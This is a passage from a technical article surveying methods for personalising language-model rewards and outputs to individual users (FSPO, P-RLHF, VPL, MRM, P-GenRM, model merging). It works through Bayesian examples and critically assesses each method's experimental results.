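MaxMin-RLHF groups users whose choices are already in the training data. A new user has made no choices yet, and few people would compare thousands of reviews before using the model. But the language model can already write both glowing and scathing reviews, so a few choices can be enough to infer which kind the user prefers.

### What two choices reveal

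Assume that a newcomer is equally likely to be like Anna or like Ben, and that users of both types pick their favourite kind of review 90% of the time. The newcomer twice compares a positive review with a negative one, and picks the positive one both times. Someone like Anna is nine times as likely as someone like Ben to make each of those choices. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by these ratios:

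$$\frac{P(\text{like Anna})}{P(\text{like Ben})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 81$$

Odds of 81 to 1 mean a probability of 81/82, or 98.8%. One choice would have given 90%, and a third positive choice would give 99.9%.

A user's two choices don't always agree. Of 100 newcomers, about 81 pick their favourite kind of review twice. Another 18 pick one of each kind, which returns the odds to their starting value. The remaining one picks the wrong kind twice, so the calculation gives a 98.8% probability to the wrong preference.

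The reviews also have to differ in sentiment. If both are equally glowing, Anna and Ben are equally likely to pick either one, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same however many such pairs the newcomer compares. Pairs that differ in two ways are ambiguous. For example, there might be four equally common types of user, who want positive, negative, short or long reviews and don't care about anything else. A newcomer who picks a short rave over a long, scathing review is then 45% likely to want positive reviews and 45% likely to want short ones. If she next picks a long rave over a short, scathing review, these probabilities become 81% and 9%.

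A system could learn a user's preferences faster by choosing which pairs to show. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes Bayesian active learning, which picks the comparisons that most reduce uncertainty about the user's reward, but notes that such methods often need many queries in practice.

The even starting odds are an assumption too. If 70% of users are like Anna, two negative choices make a newcomer 97.2% likely to be like Ben, instead of 98.8%. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, 2026) proposes learning the starting odds from earlier users. In the paper's tutoring test, a simulated student asks a few questions and chooses between two answers to each, written in two of six teaching styles. The system combines what it learned from earlier students with the current student's choices so far.

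### Training a model to learn from examples

Bayes' rule needs a list of user types and a probability for every choice, which nobody has for real tastes. Singh and colleagues instead train a language model to go straight from a user's choices to a suitable text. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), borrows from meta-learning, in which a model trains on many small tasks so that it can pick up a new one from a handful of examples. Here each user is a task. One training step goes as follows:

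1. Draw a user at random, then draw a few of that user's preference pairs (four or eight in the main experiments).
2. Write these pairs into the prompt, marking which response the user preferred.
3. Draw another of the same user's pairs and add its question to the prompt, but not the user's choice.
4. Compute the loss on this held-out pair and adjust the model's weights to reduce it.

When a user comes up again during training, the program draws a new set of examples. The data only have to record which choices came from the same person. After training, all users share the same fixed weights. To personalise the model for a new user, the system puts that person's choices into the prompt.

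The loss comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. Write $p$ for the whole prompt, which consists of the user's examples followed by the new question. As in DPO, the model's preference for $y_w$ over $y_l$ is a difference between two log-ratios:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w|p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|p)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l|p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|p)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

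DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, whereas IPO's is lowest when $h$ equals the target, $1/(2\beta)$. Singh and colleagues recommend $\beta = 0.005$, which makes the target 100.

Minimising this loss pushes the model towards the same inference as Bayes' rule. Let $H$ be the model's preference for a positive review over a negative one, $t$ the target, and $q$ the probability, given the examples in the prompt, that the user picks the positive review. The average loss is then $q(H-t)^2 + (1-q)(H+t)^2$, which is smallest at $H = (2q-1)t$. In the 70/30 population, this gives:

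| Examples in the prompt | User is like Anna | Next choice is positive (*q*) | Best *H*, as a multiple of *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 66% | 0.32 |
| One positive choice, one negative | 70% | 66% | 0.32 |
| Two positive choices | 99.5% | 90% | 0.79 |
| Two negative choices | 2.8% | 12% | −0.76 |

With no examples, or with examples that cancel out, FSPO can do no better than behave like the shared model. With two negative choices in the prompt, it should favour negative text almost as strongly as a model trained for Ben's group alone, for which *H* would be −0.80. A real network only approximates these values, and it can learn to do so only if the training users are varied and each user's choices are consistent.

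### Describing the user first

In an optional version of FSPO, the model writes a description of the user before it answers. It learns to predict the description from the user's examples, and then to answer using both. For a new user, it generates its own description.

Singh and colleagues argue that a model writes better from a description of the user's preference than from the raw pairs, because language models are already good at following instructions. A model can act on "Wants short, negative reviews" more easily than on eight pairs of long texts. The system can also store the description and reuse it for later questions.

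Training this step requires a true description of every user, which is available for simulated users because they are built from one, but not for real people. *FaST* (2025) includes an untrained version among the methods it compares. This version prompts a model to describe the user from their choices and then answer the question in the same conversation.

### Making the simulated users diverse and consistent

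Singh and colleagues generated more than a million preference pairs because they found no suitable public dataset of real users. They argue that the data must be diverse, so that what the model learns carries over to new users, and consistent, so that a user's examples predict that user's other choices.

For the review task, the researchers compiled a list of popular films, television shows, anime and books. Several language models, some much larger than the one they would train, wrote the reviews, each for a randomly chosen persona. In another task, Roleplay, which consists of everyday questions from a wide range of users, this approach gave answers that were too similar, so a model first listed different viewpoints on a question and then answered from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, using a recipe book or taking a class.

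A language model labelled each pair by using the user's description to pick the response that user would prefer. The experimenters gave it each pair twice, in opposite orders, and dropped the pair if its choice changed.

As a side effect, this filter probably left mostly informative examples. A labeller simulating a user who cares only about sentiment has no reason to prefer either of two equally positive reviews, so its choice may well depend on the order in which they appear, and the filter would then remove the pair. A real user's history would also contain pairs that reveal nothing, so a real user might need to supply more examples than a simulated one.

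Vague descriptions caused another kind of inconsistency. A simulated user whose description doesn't mention diet might prefer vegan cakes in one pair of responses and steakhouses in the next. Singh and colleagues had a model such as GPT-4o go through each user's pairs. When the description didn't settle the choice, the model picked a response at random and added a detail to the description so that a later labeller would choose the same way. They then relabelled all the pairs using the finished description. The random picks also make the simulated users less stereotyped than ones a language model would invent on its own.

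Finally, they measured how often users disagreed with one another and regenerated data where disagreement was too high, so that what the model learned from one user would help with others. That makes sense for training, but it also helps a single model shared by all users, which does well wherever users agree.

### The Reviews experiment

The simulated users in the Reviews task differ in whether they prefer positive or negative reviews and concise or verbose ones. Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, using a dataset with 130,000 pairs for training and development and 32,400 for testing. GPT-4o read the user's description and chose between the trained model's review and the untrained model's. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the trained or prompted model's review when the prompt contained eight of the user's pairs.

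| Method | Trained users | Interpolated users |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no examples | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Untrained model, with examples | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| Supervised training on preferred responses, with examples | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| FSPO | 80.4% | 73.6% |

According to the appendix, "interpolated" users don't occur in the preference data. One of its two example users wants concise, negative reviews, and the other wants verbose, negative ones. Each training user apparently had a preference about either length or sentiment, while interpolated users have both. The test therefore measures whether the model can combine preferences that appeared separately in training, not whether it can pick up an entirely new one, such as a liking for sarcasm.

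FSPO did nearly as well with four pairs (78.4% and 71.3%) as with eight, which fits the calculation that two informative choices are usually enough to identify a user's preference. For interpolated users, supervised training came within three points of FSPO, so most of the improvement over plain prompting came from training on good responses with examples in the prompt, and only a little came from the preference loss.

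The sample reviews in the appendix are less impressive than the win rates. For the user who wanted concise, negative reviews, the model's review called *The Dark Knight* "a thrilling ride", praised the action and the cast, and concluded that the film was fun but forgettable. Ben would probably want something harsher. The verbose, negative review was savage, but it was about the sequel, *The Dark Knight Rises*, instead of *The Dark Knight*, as requested. A judge that mainly checks whether a review fits the user's description could easily miss this error.

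### How much of the gain comes from personalisation?

The Reviews results don't include a shared model trained on everyone's pairs, so they don't isolate the gain from personalisation. GPT-4o was instructed to consider quality as well as the user's description, and some of the training responses came from larger models, so training may have improved the reviews for all users. A shared model would have difficulty fitting opposite tastes in sentiment, but the results don't show how close it would have come to 80.4%.

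They did make this comparison for Roleplay, which has 1,500 personas of different ages, genders and locations. They tested the model on users and questions that were not in its training data.

| Method | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Shared model trained with IPO, no user information | 72.4% |
| Untrained model, with examples | 63.2% |
| Supervised training on preferred responses, with examples | 62.8% |
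| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with user description | 90.3% |
| Untrained model given the true persona | 90.9% |

The shared model gained 22.4 points over the untrained one without any information about the user, and FSPO added another 10.2. About two-thirds of FSPO's total gain therefore didn't depend on that information. FSPO's win rate rose from 65.7% with one example to 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, so with four examples it only matched the shared model, which used none.

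Roleplay personas have dozens of traits, from diet to taste in films, and a few choices can't identify them all. Singh and colleagues note that $N$ choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ users, so a fixed set of eight pairs can distinguish at most 256, far fewer than the 1,500 personas. A preference for positive or negative text is a single binary trait, so fewer examples should be enough, and the shared model should do worse because it can't satisfy users with opposite preferences. Both differences suggest that personalisation matters more in Reviews than in Roleplay.

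With the description step, FSPO's win rate was almost as high as that of an untrained model that had read the true persona. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that FSPO recovers the description, but the example in their appendix only partly supports that claim. The true persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger in North America who values long-term financial security. The model described a nature lover who cares more about human connection than about technology and material wealth, and left out her age and her blog. FSPO could also have reached a similar win rate with a worse description, because it had trained on preferred responses and the model that read the true persona had not.

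#### A second team's results

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same Llama model on the same data, with four of each user's pairs as examples for Reviews and eight for Roleplay. It also trained the description step without true descriptions. One model writes eight candidate descriptions from a user's pairs. The reward for each description depends on how well it helps a second model distinguish the user's preferred response from the rejected one, and reinforcement learning makes the better descriptions more probable. The table shows win rates against the untrained model with no user information, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

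| What the writing model received | Writing model | Reviews | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pairs | untrained | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Description from an untrained model | untrained | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| Description from a trained model | untrained | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| Raw pairs | trained | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| Description from a trained model | trained | 88.1% | 70.1% |

The method in the fourth row is the closest to FSPO. It did even better on Reviews than the original FSPO, but on Roleplay GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers. Chen and colleagues used DPO instead of IPO and trained on 20,000 examples, whereas the original Roleplay data had 362,000 for training and development. They also ran each experiment only once. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the method's success on Reviews looks more robust than its success on Roleplay.

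On Reviews, descriptions written by an untrained model raised the win rate by four points over raw pairs. Descriptions from a trained model raised it by more than 27 points and were about a tenth as long as the pairs. They also worked with other companies' models. Like the original Reviews results, though, these results have no pooled baseline, so they compare ways of using information about a user but don't measure how much that information adds.

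### Do models notice which response the user preferred?

FSPO relies on the model connecting each label in the prompt to the right response. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that reward models often fail to do this. They trained two small reward models with four of a user's labelled pairs in the prompt. They then swapped the preferred and rejected labels in some of those pairs, leaving the texts unchanged, and kept only the swaps that should reverse the user's choice on a new pair. In the calculation above, swapping the labels on two positive choices would turn odds of 81 to 1 into 1 to 81. Only 14% of the models' predictions that were right before the swap changed.

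The models did make some use of the examples. With two types of simulated user, adding examples raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B from 48% to 97% on the training data, but the model was only 53% accurate on new pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the examples. That could help a model memorise a training case, because the set of examples identifies the case, but it doesn't help the model predict a new pair. Explicitly instructing the models to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. It raised the share of reversed predictions from 7% to 9% on one dataset and lowered it from 21% to 8% on another.

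#### Writing the labels into the weights

Their remedy is preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), which stores a user's choices in a small part of the network's weights. When the model reads a response, it produces a vector of internal activations at the last token. Call this vector $k^+$ for the preferred response in an example and $k^-$ for the rejected one. For each example, the program updates a weight matrix $W$ in every sixth layer:

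$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $v$ is a learned direction derived from the reward model's last layer. When the model scores a new response with activations $k$, the update adds $\eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)\cdot k$ to the layer's output. In the simplest case, where $v$ points in the direction that raises the score, the update raises the scores of responses that resemble the preferred text more than the rejected one.

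If one component of $k$ is +1 for positive text and −1 for negative text, Anna's choice of a positive review over a negative one contributes +2 to that component, which raises the scores of positive reviews. Ben's opposite choice contributes −2. Two equally positive reviews contribute zero, so the model learns nothing about a user's sentiment preference from that pair.

Swapping all the labels reverses the sign of the whole update. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a network with a single such layer, this exactly reverses the update's effect on the difference between two responses' scores. The prediction may stay the same if the model strongly favoured one response to begin with. In their test, 78% of predictions changed after a swap. P-TTT was also at least 1.7 times as fast as keeping the examples in the prompt, because the model doesn't have to process them again for each new response.

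The next table gives the percentage of new choices that each method predicted correctly, first for Qwen2.5-0.5B and then for Llama 3.2 1B. All the users were simulated. In the two-type data, one type of user always prefers the more helpful response and the other always prefers the more honest one. The four-type data add a type that prefers better instruction following and a type that prefers greater truthfulness. In the last column, a different weighted mixture of ten existing reward models determines each user's preferences.

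| Method | Two types | Four types | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9 / 49.9 | 58.4 / 58.5 | 48.8 / 50.0 |
| Examples in the prompt | 53.3 / 51.9 | 60.5 / 60.1 | 51.1 / 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning a few weights for each user | 69.6 / 70.7 | 59.4 / 62.3 | 58.2 / 57.4 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 / 74.5 | 64.0 / 64.6 | 61.3 / 62.5 |

Examples in the prompt added only a few points to the shared model, and variational preference learning, which compresses a user's choices into a short list of numbers, added almost nothing. P-TTT did best throughout. But with only two types of user, both perfectly consistent in their choices, one informative example is enough to identify the type, so 75% is still far below what should be possible. Some of the errors must occur because such small models struggle to judge which response is more honest or more helpful.

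#### Does the objection apply to FSPO?

Wang and colleagues didn't test FSPO, which may be less vulnerable because it uses a larger model and far more training data. It also draws new examples each time a user comes up, which makes it harder to memorise a case by its examples. On PRISM, the dataset of real people's ratings, Singh and colleagues report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, against 61.7% for a shared model trained with IPO. This result is hard to reconcile with *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, in which personal information improved predictions on PRISM by only 0.13 percentage points. The FSPO appendix describes the PRISM test in one paragraph, without enough detail to explain the difference.

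The POPI results are better evidence about sentiment. Chen and colleagues' model with four raw pairs in the prompt learned to favour the right response in 95% of held-out Reviews comparisons. Anna's examples and Ben's would both pair positive reviews with negative ones, so only the labels could show the model which kind each of them prefers. If users were split about evenly between the two preferences, a model that ignored the labels would be right only about half the time on pairs that differ in sentiment. Sentiment may be easier to recognise in a text than honesty or helpfulness, which would make the labels easier to use. A direct check would be to swap the labels in Ben's examples and see whether FSPO starts writing him positive reviews.

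## How can a reward model or a set of weights represent many different users?

FSPO stores a user's raw choices and has the model reread them with every request. A system can instead store a compact record of the preferences it infers from those choices. The designs below differ mainly in how they represent the user, $u$, in the personalised reward $r(x,y,u)$. Here $u$ can be a learned list of numbers, a few weights on shared rewards, a written description, or a rule for combining several trained models.

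### A learned embedding for each user

A language model converts each word-piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduce P-RLHF, which gives each user some extra embeddings and places them in front of the prompt. Each request then begins with a few invented "words" that stand for the user who sent it. Training adjusts these extra embeddings along with the language model, using everyone's preference pairs and a record of who made each choice.

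The simplest version writes Anna's embedding as $e_0 + o_{\text{Anna}}$, where $e_0$ is a generic part that all users share and $o_{\text{Anna}}$ is her own offset. In another version, the model learns $K$ shared vectors, and each user's embedding is a weighted mixture of them. With ten invented words per user, as in the smaller experiments, and 4,096 numbers in each, the first version stores about 41,000 numbers for Anna. With $K = 10$, the second stores ten, which are her mixture weights. If Anna has also described herself in writing, the model reads the description as ordinary text.

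The loss is DPO's, applied twice to each pair. Define a user's margin as

$$m_u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

and let $m_0$ be the same quantity when the prompt starts with the generic embedding alone. Training minimises

$$-\alpha \log \sigma(m_u) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(m_0)$$

The first term fits each choice using the identity of the user who made it, and the second fits the same choice without that information. In the 70/30 example, the first term pushes the margin for a positive review over a negative one towards 2.2 for Anna and −2.2 for Ben. The second pushes the generic margin towards the pooled value of 0.66.

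A new user gets the generic embedding, so Ben would at first receive the same mildly positive reviews that a shared model writes. If he describes his taste, the model can use the description immediately, but if he only makes choices, the system has to train an offset for him before those choices have any effect.

#### The P-RLHF experiments

Li and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-J 6B, a model from 2021, with forum posts and pairs of summaries. They took the ten most active annotators in a public dataset and replaced their real choices with simulated ones, in which seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven but produced no text for the other three. With the generic embedding, it behaved much like a model trained with ordinary DPO.

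Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as a success because they are the best possible answer for someone who always prefers shorter text. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user whose choices always follow the same preference has an infinite reward gap, which no KL penalty can offset. Similarly, if a simulated Ben always picked the more negative review, his ideal text would be the most hostile one the model can write, whether or not it is a good review. If he picked the more negative review only 90% of the time, the gap would be finite and this problem wouldn't arise, so experimenters should make simulated users somewhat inconsistent.

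The second experiment tested preferences closer to tone. It used Tulu-7B, a 2023 model, and six simulated users whose choices GPT-4 had labelled. Two of these users were the friendly and unfriendly pair from the max-min experiments. The model had to learn each preference from choices alone. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers to 50 prompts with three alternatives.

| P-RLHF compared with | Friendly user | Unfriendly user | Mean of six users |
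|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B before preference training | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Shared model trained with DPO | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Tulu-7B with the preference written in the prompt | 59% | 76% | 70% |

On the same pair, the max-min model beat its untrained version less than 60% of the time. The base models and training methods differ, but the gap is so large that most of it probably comes from having information about the user. However, GPT-4 judged answers only on the stated preference, so an answer could win for the unfriendly user just by being rude.

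The third experiment used Llama 3 8B and real participants from PRISM. The baseline was a DPO model that was given each participant's demographic details and stated preferences but had no user embeddings. GPT-4o role-played 20 participants and compared the models on 76 turns from their conversations. P-RLHF won 64% of comparisons when it used separate offsets and 66% when it used 100 shared vectors.

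These figures overstate the advantage. Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two evenly matched models would both score above 50%. Ten of the 20 participants had not appeared in training, so for them P-RLHF used the generic embedding and had no more personal information than the baseline. A version without the written descriptions won 51% on the same 20 people and 65% on a larger sample of 70, which suggests that 20 people are too few for a stable estimate.

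### Inferring the embedding from choices

P-RLHF stores an embedding under each user's name. Variational preference learning (VPL) trains an encoder, a network that reads a user's choices and produces the embedding directly. It can therefore handle someone who wasn't in the training data, without changing any weights. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built it in these steps:

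1. A language model converts both responses in each of the user's labelled pairs into lists of numbers.
2. A small network combines the two lists into one summary per pair, with the preferred response in a fixed position.
3. An attention layer, which weighs the summaries against each other, turns them into a mean and a spread for a short vector $z$.
4. The reward model receives a new response together with a $z$ drawn from that distribution, and outputs a score.

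Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|\text{choices})}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\text{choices})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ is a fixed starting distribution, the prior. The first term rewards a $z$ that helps predict the user's other choices. The second charges for every departure from the prior, so the encoder should move $z$ only as far as the evidence justifies. If $z$ were a single number that multiplied a text's positivity, Anna's choices would give a positive $z$ and Ben's a negative one. Two contradictory choices would leave it close to the prior, much as they leave the odds unchanged in Bayes' rule.

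#### Accuracy on simulated users

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with two older models, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, and measured how often the reward model predicted a simulated user's choice. In the Pets data, two users agree about the best and worst of four animals but rank the middle two in opposite orders. The table includes only the pairs on which these users disagree. In the other datasets, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, each user judges answers by a single attribute.

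| Data | Model | Shared reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, opposed pairs | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two types of user | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Two types of user | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four types of user | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The Pets result shows that VPL can separate users with directly opposed tastes, such as Anna and Ben. When the experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels in the users' examples, VPL still beat the shared model, and longer lists of examples made it more resistant to the errors. The benefit of longer lists fits a simple calculation. If each label is wrong a quarter of the time, a majority vote over two labels identifies the user's type 75% of the time (with a coin deciding ties), and a vote over eight does so 93% of the time. With half of the labels flipped, the examples carry no information, and VPL did no better than the shared model.

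VPL barely helped in Wang and colleagues' tests on similar users. One possible reason for the conflict with Poddar and colleagues' results is that Poddar and colleagues drew every user's examples from a small fixed pool of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. An encoder can memorise what each answer to a fixed survey reveals, but that wouldn't help it interpret choices from ordinary conversation. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge the fixed survey as a limitation. This limitation may not matter much for sentiment, because a developer could ask every new user about the same four pairs of film reviews.

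#### When users' rewards have different scales

The size of a reward gap doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect the text a model writes. Suppose VPL learns a gap of 2.2 for Anna and −22 for Ben. It correctly predicts which review each of them prefers, but with the same β, Ben's model would be far more extreme. Ben's gap is hard to estimate if he made only a few choices and they were perfectly consistent.

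Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward with the probability that a text would beat another text drawn at random from the data:

$$\tilde r(x,y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z) - r(x,y',z)\big)\big]$$

If half the reviews are positive, a positive review scores 0.7 for Anna, because she prefers it to a negative one 90% of the time and to another positive one 50% of the time. A negative review scores 0.3. This is a Borda count with one voter, and it keeps everyone's scores between 0 and 1. It also discards some information about how strongly people feel, since even an infinitely strong preference would only raise the difference between Anna's two scores from 0.4 to 0.5.

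In simulated robot tasks, the rescaled rewards led to better behaviour, and VPL halved the number of questions it needed by selecting the most informative ones. Poddar and colleagues tested only reward models in their language experiments, so their results don't show whether VPL makes a language model write reviews that suit Ben.

### A few weights on shared rewards

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) stores less about each user than the other designs. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write each person's reward as

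$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where all users share the base rewards $\phi_k$ and only the weights $w_{u,k}$ are personal. The main experiments use $K = 2$, so the system stores two numbers per user. The weights can be negative, so if one base reward measured positivity, Ben could share it with Anna and have a weight of the opposite sign. The developers don't choose what the base rewards measure, though, and training might not produce one for positivity.

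The novelty is in the starting weights. A newcomer begins at $w_0$, and the system takes one or a few gradient steps on their choices. Each step changes the weights in the direction that makes those choices more probable. Training rehearses this procedure:

1. Take a user's data and set aside 10% as examples and 90% as a test.
2. Start from $w_0$ and take one step on the examples, which gives personal weights $w_u$.
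3. Measure the loss of $w_u$ on the test part.
4. Adjust $w_0$ and the base rewards so that this loss would have been lower.

The procedure therefore trains starting weights that can be adapted to an individual user with a small amount of evidence, whereas pooled training produces weights that already fit the average user.

If a single base reward is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, then with weight $w$ a positive review's reward is $2w$ higher than a negative one's. Suppose the starting weight is 0.33, which matches the pooled gap of 0.66, and Ben picks a negative review over a positive one. The slope of the loss is $2\sigma(0.66)$, or 1.32, so a step of size α moves his weight to $0.33 - 1.32\alpha$. With α = 1, the new weight is −0.99, close to the −1.1 that suits him. With α = 0.001, it is 0.329, and he continues to get positive reviews.

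Cai and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 on PRISM. Steps this small barely change users' weights unless training makes the base rewards large enough to compensate. If it doesn't, most of the accuracy comes from a better shared model. But accuracy for new users rose as they supplied more examples, so the steps have some effect.

#### Results on real people's choices

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on 1,287 PRISM participants and on 40 annotators of forum summaries. They built it on scores and embeddings from Skywork-Reward, an open reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on half of the people, and the rest supplied a few examples afterwards. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over people. The summaries column shows results with 100 training pairs per annotator.

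| Method | PRISM | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| MRM, first version of Skywork-Reward | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| MRM, second version of Skywork-Reward | 65.3 | 69.6 |

Most of the baselines used the first version of Skywork-Reward, so the fair comparison on PRISM is between 64.9 and 64.4. VPL, which had gained about 25 points with two types of simulated user, gained nothing on PRISM. Real participants disagree less neatly than simulated users designed to disagree, and each participant supplied only about six conversations, half of which were used for testing.

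MRM also gives extra weight in training to the users it predicts worst. This has a similar aim to max-min training, but it can do less harm to other users because each person keeps their own weights. Accuracy on the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM participants was 37.9% with the extra weight and 37.5% without it. Both figures are below chance, but selecting the lowest scores also selects for bad luck. If the model were right 65% of the time for every participant and each had ten test choices, the worst tenth would average about 37%. The low accuracy therefore isn't good evidence that some people have unusual tastes that the model gets backwards.

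Cai and colleagues didn't use the rewards to train a model that writes text, so it is unclear whether readers would notice a half-point gain in accuracy.

### A written persona and scoring rubric

P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a reward model that writes its reasoning in words, whereas the stored record in the previous designs is a list of numbers that nobody can read. Given a question, some of the user's past choices and any preferences they have stated, it describes the user, lists weighted criteria, scores each candidate response against them and adds up the weighted scores. For Ben, it might write that he enjoys sharp criticism, give "willing to condemn the film" a weight of 60%, and then score two reviews accordingly.

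The method writes a new persona for every question, so its criteria can depend on the situation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who wants short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. A single fixed weight on length would average these two preferences.

Training has three stages. The model first learns to imitate sample evaluations that passed a filter. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for scoring the user's preferred response higher and for covering the preferences that the user stated or the researchers generated, as judged by a second language model. The last stage adds increasingly difficult pairs of responses. Removing either reward lowered accuracy, but removing the one for correct predictions lowered it more.

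#### Borrowing from similar users

A persona inferred from a few choices may be wrong. P-GenRM reduces this risk by writing several personas for the same user and averaging their scores. It also borrows from other people. During preparation, the system converts the written preferences of all known users into embeddings and sorts them into 50 clusters, each with a central "prototype" that further training adjusts to predict its members' choices. At test time it assigns the user to the nearest prototype, finds the most similar users there, and scores the response from their point of view too:

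$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j^{\text{similar}}$$

The similar users together always get half of the weight, however many there are. This helps if the system finds other people like Ben. But "loves glowing film reviews" and "loves scathing film reviews" are similar sentences, so an embedding might place them close together. If all the users matched to Ben were actually like Anna, and every score had the same strength, their scores would exactly cancel his own preference.

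Zhang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version, based on Llama 3.1, on real people's choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept only the cases where personal information should matter. The figures are percentages of choices predicted correctly.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| P-GenRM, one persona | 72.7 | 65.3 |
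| 16 personas | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| 32 personas | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| 16 personas and 8 similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 16 personas and 16 similar users | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| 8 similar users only | 66.9 | 57.7 |

Predictions from similar users alone were no better than the shared model's on Chatbot Arena and were worse on PRISM. Adding eight similar users to 16 personas improved predictions, but 32 personas alone did almost as well, so the main benefit of similar users is that the system has to write 24 evaluations instead of 32. Increasing the number of similar users from eight to 16 lowered performance by more than three points on both datasets. The total weight given to similar users stayed the same, so the drop was presumably because the additional users were less similar.

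P-GenRM also reasons in writing before it scores, while the shared reward model only outputs a number, so some of P-GenRM's advantage could come from reasoning about the answers rather than from knowing the user. A separate test with OpenAI's o3 on part of PRISM gives a rough idea of how much knowing the user adds. o3 was right 62.4% of the time when it reasoned without any information about the user, 64.0% when it first inferred a persona, and 66.2% when it also had the user's stated style requirements and attribute ratings. These gains are modest, and more than half of the total comes from the stated preferences.

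Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on new users with a question-answering dataset that has short user histories. P-GenRM ranked six answers to each question, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.52 for the untrained Llama model. Other language models produced the reference rankings from each user's rubric, so the test measures agreement between models more than user satisfaction.

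### Merging separately trained models

The last design doesn't need the model to recognise anyone. Its developers train a separate copy of the language model for each preference and then average the copies' weights in whatever proportions suit the user:

$$\theta = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full list of weights of the copy trained for preference $i$. Each copy is usually called an expert. The result is one ordinary model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the experts.

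It is surprising that this works at all, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, and averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually ruins both. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, argue that it works when all experts start from the same pretrained model, since further training then moves the weights only a short distance. They state the condition as a working hypothesis. For each reward $R_k$, the merged model should score at least as well as the weighted average of the experts' scores:

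$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

They tested this by training experts from LLaMA-7B with pairs of reward models, then merging the experts at different values of λ. The alternative is to train a new model for each mixture of rewards chosen in advance, which takes many training runs. Merging fell short of an ideal trade-off by 0.367 on news summaries and 1.176 on forum summaries, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for retraining. Merging therefore came close to retraining with only two training runs. One task was writing film reviews, but both of its reward models judged whether a review was adequate, so it didn't test a trade-off between positive and negative sentiment.

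#### Personalized Soups

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied merging to users who each combine several preferences. The researchers defined three dimensions, each with two opposite sides: expertise, friendliness, and whether answers are concise or thorough. The max-min experiments later reused the expertise and friendliness preferences. GPT-4 labelled the preferred answers, and the researchers trained six Tulu-7B experts, one for each side. Each of the eight simulated users took one side of every dimension and got a model merged from the three matching experts.

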